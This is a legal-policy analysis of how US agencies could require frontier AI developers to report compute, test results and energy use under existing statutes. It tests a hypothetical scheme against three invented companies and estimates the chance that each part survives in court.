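Due process usually doesn't entitle a company to an individual hearing on a rule that covers a whole industry, but a company that officials single out can demand notice, reasons and a chance to respond. In an emergency, officials can act before providing these. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city officials seize food they believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards.

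Commerce could have defended on that basis the 90-minute deadline that its June letter set for Anthropic, if it had promptly given the company reasons and a hearing. But Harvard Law Review observes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Without that explanation, Anthropic could not easily respond to the officials' concern.

The criteria must also be clear enough to follow. A threshold of 10^26 operations easily meets this standard. A duty covering "state-of-the-art" models with national security risks could be challenged as vague, although Bernal's ruling suggests that a list of examples can make a loose phrase clear enough.

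### Contract terms that reach other models

A developer can waive many of these objections by agreement, so the government has reason to put the duties in a contract. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) limits that strategy. Congress had funded groups fighting HIV abroad on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition, 6–2. The government may choose which activities to fund, but it may not use the funding to control speech outside the programme.

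A clause requiring test scores for the model that an agency buys stays within the programme, but one requiring the supplier to assess the risks of all its models reaches beyond it and also compels the supplier to state judgments. Requiring compute figures for other models is an intermediate case, because the company must report facts rather than profess a belief. A term that held back the supplier's releases to private customers would be the hardest to defend if a court treated those releases as speech.

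The best reply is that nobody has to sell to the government. That argument has defeated drug companies that object to negotiating prices with Medicare, even though they say their only alternatives are to leave Medicare and Medicaid or pay heavy excise taxes (Fritze and Luhby, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects big pharma appeals challenging negotiated drug prices in Medicare*). The government has won every ruling on the merits so far (National Law Review, 2026, *Supreme Court Turns Away First Wave of Negotiation Program Challenges*), and in May the Supreme Court declined to hear six appeals. But Medicare was bargaining over drugs that it pays for, so those rulings support a condition on the model the government buys much better than a condition on everything else the supplier makes.

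### Which duties are most exposed

From most to least exposed, the four duties rank as follows:

1. A release hold. Courts have not decided whether a model or its answers are speech, and no drafting by an agency can settle that. If they are, a court can stop the hold altogether.
2. Government access. The objections are serious, especially to copying weights, but a warrant deals with most of the Fourth Amendment problem and compensation with most of the Fifth.
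3. Test reporting. Officials can avoid the main objection by asking for scores and leaving out questions about acceptable risk.
4. Compute reporting. Recent rulings favour this kind of factual demand, and the government can protect trade secrets by keeping the answers confidential.

On the second and third points, the constitutional risk depends on how officials design the reporting and testing duties. A two-week test under a warrant, run through the developer's own interface, would be safer from constitutional challenge than requiring the developer to write an assessment of whether its model might cause a catastrophe.

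## A specimen scheme tested duty by duty

An administration that wanted to use the existing powers together would do best to start with the demands that each statute supports most clearly. The scheme below is hypothetical, and no agency has proposed it. It has five parts:

1. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), US companies report their large clusters and training runs to BIS every quarter, using the thresholds from the 2024 proposal.
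2. Under IEEPA, US cloud companies report foreign customers who rent chips for a training run of that size.
3. Under the Procurement Act, a company that supplies a frontier model to an agency hands over the results of specified security tests on that version and lets CAISI examine it.
4. Under ECRA, a company needs a licence to send frontier model weights abroad. BIS approves the transfer only after seeing test results and, in the riskiest cases, only after CAISI has examined the model.
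5. Under the Federal Energy Administration Act, data centres of at least 1 megawatt (MW) report their energy use to the Energy Information Administration (EIA) once a year.

The scheme leaves out the demands most likely to fail in court: ordering new tests under the DPA, treating remote use of a model as an export, and holding back a release within the United States. Even this modest version would require BIS to revive or replace its unenforced control on model weights, the President to sign a new order for the cloud reports, and Congress to extend the DPA beyond 11 December.

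### Three developers

The three companies are invented too. Tradewind, a California company, sells its model to two federal agencies and to customers in Europe. It trains the model on chips rented from an American cloud company and keeps a copy of the weights in Frankfurt to give European customers faster answers.

Openfield is a Canadian company that rents a cluster in Virginia. It publishes its weights for anyone to download and has no government contract.

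Stillwater owns a cluster of 100,000 chips in Ohio, where it is training its first model. It has no customers and has announced no release date.

In the table, "strong" means the statute's wording or past rulings clearly support the duty. "Fair" means the wording supports the duty but no court has tested it on AI.

| Duty | Tradewind | Openfield | Stillwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | DPA: fair | IEEPA, through its cloud company: fair | DPA: fair |
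| Test reporting | Procurement Act, for the version it supplies: strong. ECRA, for weights sent abroad: strong once BIS controls them | None | None, unless foreign staff can inspect the weights (ECRA: fair) |
| Government access | Same two statutes and limits as for test reporting: strong | None | Same exception as for test reporting: fair |
| Release hold | ECRA, only for weights sent abroad: strong once BIS controls them | None | None on a release in the United States |

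Tradewind faces the most duties because it wants a contract and a licence. It could avoid needing the licence by deleting the Frankfurt copy and serving Europeans from California, since the scheme does not treat remote use as an export.

The government would learn of Openfield's training run while it was under way but would learn nothing about how the model behaves. Published software and data are generally outside the export rules, though *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that posting non-public data to the internet can count as an export. BIS might therefore require a licence if Openfield gave a foreign partner an early copy. Openfield could avoid this requirement by releasing the weights to everyone on the same day. An American publisher of open weights would report its compute under the DPA instead, and the government would have no more access to its tests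 than to Openfield's.

Stillwater would have to tell BIS how much computing power it has and uses. BIS could require a licence for its model only if foreign staff could inspect the weights, and Stillwater can easily prevent that. The scheme would therefore yield no test results from the company whose release nobody could undo, and probably none from the company that outsiders know least about.

### What the energy survey would reveal

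At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Stillwater's cluster draws 140 MW. At full load for a year, it would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours, more electricity than 100,000 average American homes use, so EIA would be very unlikely to miss it.

A training run of 10^26 operations would take a cluster of this size about 29 days and use about 97 gigawatt-hours, or 8 per cent of the annual total. From that total, EIA could calculate that Stillwater had enough electricity for about 12 such runs, but it could not tell whether the company had trained 12 models, one much larger model, or none.

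The figure would also arrive late because, Voltgrid News reports, each survey would collect data for the previous year. If Stillwater switched its cluster on in March 2027 and finished training in April, its electricity use would first appear in the 2028 survey. The survey is at least cheap to answer. EIA expects its 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each, at a combined cost of about $1.16 million.

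An overseer would mainly want the EIA survey as a cross-check on the reports owners send to BIS. If the survey lists a 140 MW site whose owner has sent no report, BIS would have reason to ask the owner why, but it can do so only if EIA is allowed to share the site's address.

### Passing reports between agencies

EIA could not pass on the answers if it collected them under its statistical confidentiality pledge. EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) changed that pledge to respondents because of a federal law on the cybersecurity of government networks.

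The energy statute itself allows more sharing. In a 1979 case that Shell Oil brought against the Energy Department, a federal court in Delaware held that the Federal Energy Administration Act let the department give companies' proprietary data to any federal agency with a legitimate need for it. The Department of Justice's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) cites that ruling. EIA could therefore send the few largest sites a separate form, without the statistical pledge, and share the answers with BIS. Companies would probably resist that form more. According to Utility Dive, when cryptocurrency miners sued over the 2024 survey, their trade association complained that some questions targeted proprietary data.

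It is less clear whether BIS may share DPA reports with other agencies. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) asks BIS for Stillwater's report. Section 705 bars officials from disclosing confidential information without a determination by the President, but it does not specify whether giving a report to another agency counts as disclosure.

The history of section 705 suggests that it doesn't bar disclosure to other federal agencies. According to the U.S. Code, the section once had a separate paragraph that barred disclosure of price-control records "either to the public or to another Federal agency". Congress deleted that paragraph in 1992, and the remaining rule does not mention other agencies.

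The Justice Department has also read almost identical words narrowly. The Export Administration Act of 1979 said that certain older information "shall not be published or disclosed" unless the Commerce Secretary found that withholding it was contrary to the national interest. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) conceded that these words could be read as a blanket ban. But Congress had debated the risk of competitors learning an exporter's prices and customers, so the department concluded that the ban covered only disclosure to the public. A court need not agree, and a wilful breach of section 705 can be punished with a year in prison, so a careful official would want the President's determination first. Sending the report to CAISI is less risky because CAISI and BIS are in the same department.

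The Paperwork Reduction Act gives agencies a more general permission to share information they have collected, provided no other law forbids it. The officials who receive the information take on the same secrecy duties and penalties. But the permission covers only inquiries that meet the Act's threshold of ten respondents, so an agency that questions fewer developers to avoid White House approval may lose permission to share their answers. The 1999 opinion expressed doubt that the permission covered a regulator's reports from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage finance companies, and relied on the regulator's own statute instead.

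Export files have more detailed rules. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* requires agencies that enforce export controls to exchange the licensing information they need for that work. Offices without enforcement powers may receive such information only "on a case-by-case basis". CAISI has no such powers, so BIS could send it the file on Tradewind's Frankfurt copy but could not easily justify routinely sending it every application. Congress has better access, since the chairman or senior minority member of a responsible committee can demand a file. The full committee may release confidential material if it decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest.

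IEEPA's reporting power has no comparable secrecy rule, so the cloud reports would depend on the general one, the *Trade Secrets Act*. It bars federal employees from disclosing a company's trade secrets "to any extent not authorized by law". In *Emerson Electric v. Schlesinger* (1979), the Eighth Circuit seriously doubted that Congress meant the Act to stop transfers between agencies. In its 1999 opinion, the Justice Department leaned the same way but did not decide the point. Commerce could reduce the uncertainty by listing in the IEEPA rule the agencies that may see the reports.

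Test results obtained under a contract are the easiest to share, because Tradewind can agree in the contract that the agency may give them to CAISI, BIS and the NSA.

Better sharing between agencies makes it easier for a developer to object under section 705 that the government already holds adequate data, because BIS can ask another agency for the figure.

### What an executive order can coordinate

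The President could connect the five parts with one order. In it, he could direct the agencies under his control to use the same threshold and reporting dates, and have CAISI read the reports together. He could also record his determination that withholding DPA reports from named agencies would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. The Department of Justice accepted in 1981 that the Commerce Secretary could make such a finding for a whole class of export information, and that the President could direct him to do so.

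The order could not authorise a transfer that Congress has forbidden. According to a summary by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Justice Department lawyers concluded that an executive order on reducing paperwork did not let the federal car-safety regulator give confidential business information to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 8 of the FTC Act could authorise the transfer, because Congress had used that section to let the President approve disclosures to the FTC. By the same reasoning, the President could have BIS give Stillwater's report to the FTC, but he could not release EIA's statistical answers to BIS.

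Agencies cannot solve the problem with a housekeeping rule either. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing records the company had supplied as a contractor. The Supreme Court held that a regulation makes a disclosure "authorized by law" only if Congress gave the agency power to issue that regulation.

If the order's preamble described the five parts as steps towards licensing frontier AI, challengers would quote it in court. A safer preamble would state how each agency will use its own reports: to plan defence production, trace foreign hackers, choose safe products, judge exports, or measure electricity use.

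### Removing one statute at a time

The DPA part could end without a lawsuit if the Act expires. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* records that Congress extended the Act for six years, from 2019 to 2025, but the current extension lasts only weeks. Without DPA reports, BIS would lose Stillwater's compute figures. That would leave an electricity total in EIA's confidential files, and a grid operator's register of large customers might show that the site exists. Tradewind would still hand over its test results, and a contract could require it to disclose how much computing power went into the model it supplies. Openfield's cloud company would still report.

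Losing IEEPA would mainly make it harder for BIS to learn about Openfield. BIS could try to question the cloud company under section 705, but it would have to explain how a Canadian customer's training run affects American defence production. Showing that connection is possible if the customer is using chips that military suppliers need, but much harder if chips are plentiful.

If a court struck down the contract clause, Tradewind's agency customers would have to negotiate for test results one purchase at a time. BIS could still require results before allowing the weights to be exported to Frankfurt. The two sets of tests would only partly overlap, because each agency is concerned with its own network and BIS with foreign misuse.

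Without the export conditions, the scheme would have no leverage, though Tradewind's federal customers would still get their test results. Losing the energy survey would barely affect BIS in this version, since BIS never sees the individual answers.

The scheme therefore has the most backup legal authority for Tradewind, the company that already deals with the government most. Any duty requiring Stillwater to tell BIS about its training depends on a single statute.

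### The chances of survival

This example leaves out the energy survey, which collects information about energy for an energy agency's own purposes. It assumes that each of the other four parts has a 60 per cent chance of surviving in court and that the cases are independent. The 60 per cent figure is invented, and the table suggests that some parts are safer than that.

The probability that all four duties survive is 0.6^4, or 13 per cent. The probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.4^4, or 97 per cent. Most likely, two or three will survive, which has a probability of 69 per cent. An official who promises the complete scheme will probably disappoint, though the scheme will probably still achieve something useful.

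If either the contract clause or the export licence could supply the test results the government wants from Tradewind, the chance of getting them rises from 60 per cent to 84 per cent (1 − 0.4^2). The chance of getting Stillwater's compute figures, which have no such backup, stays at 60 per cent.

The cases would not be independent, however, because one doctrine can threaten several parts at once. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the Supreme Court demands clear authorisation from Congress for any duty that serves AI oversight, and that this ruling would defeat all four parts. If the Court does not rule that way, each part has an 80 per cent chance. Each part's overall chance is still 60 per cent, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, but the combined results change:

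| Outcome | Independent cases | One ruling can defeat all four |
|---|---|---|
| All four survive | 13% | 31% |
| At least one survives | 97% | 75% |
| None survives | 3% | 25% |

A shared threat makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. The chance of complete failure rises about tenfold, although no individual part has become weaker.

No doctrine is likely to threaten the real parts so evenly. The major questions doctrine threatens a domestic DPA rule more than a control on sending weights abroad. A First Amendment ruling against compelled factual reports would threaten the DPA and IEEPA parts more than a contract the developer chose to sign. The true figures would therefore probably fall between the two columns. Mixing foreign, domestic and contractual powers gives the scheme some protection against a single ruling, though less than one might expect from the number of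 statutes it uses.

### Linked and separate drafting

Agencies could draft the specimen scheme in two ways. In a linked version, the DPA rule defines a covered model, lists the tests and gives each model a registration number. The cloud report, the contract clause and the export licence all use that definition, and a company cannot get a contract or licence without the number. In a separate version, each rule sets its own definition and does not depend on the others.

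If each part independently has a 60 per cent chance of surviving in court, the linked version has a 40 per cent chance of leaving no working part, because every other part depends on the DPA rule. The separate version has a 3 per cent chance. On average, 2.4 parts of the separate version keep working, compared with about 1.7 of the linked one. The DPA is an especially poor foundation because the rule could fall if Congress missed a vote to renew the Act, as well as if a court struck it down.

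Linking the contract and licence to the DPA rule would give the government leverage over Tradewind, because losing them would hurt far more than a $10,000 fine. But Tradewind already has good reasons to comply, and Stillwater has no contract or foreign customer to lose. The link would also make the reporting rule look like part of a licensing system, which would strengthen the legal case against the one part of the scheme that covers Stillwater.

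The most important drafting choices concern what happens after an agency receives a report. Each agency should be able to do its task using only the reports made to it. Other agencies may read those reports, but a bad answer to one agency should not automatically trigger a penalty from another. If BIS learns from a contract test that Tradewind's model is good at attacking networks, it should assess what that means for the Frankfurt copy and give its own reasons before it refuses the licence.

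Data sharing between agencies should help the scheme, but the scheme should never depend on it. If CAISI can plan its tests only when it has EIA's site list, BIS's compute figures and an agency's test results, any one of three secrecy rules can stop the planning. A safer rule would have BIS ask for a site's location and power capacity on its own form. Stillwater would have to report the same 140 MW twice, but BIS would still have the figure if EIA could not share its file.
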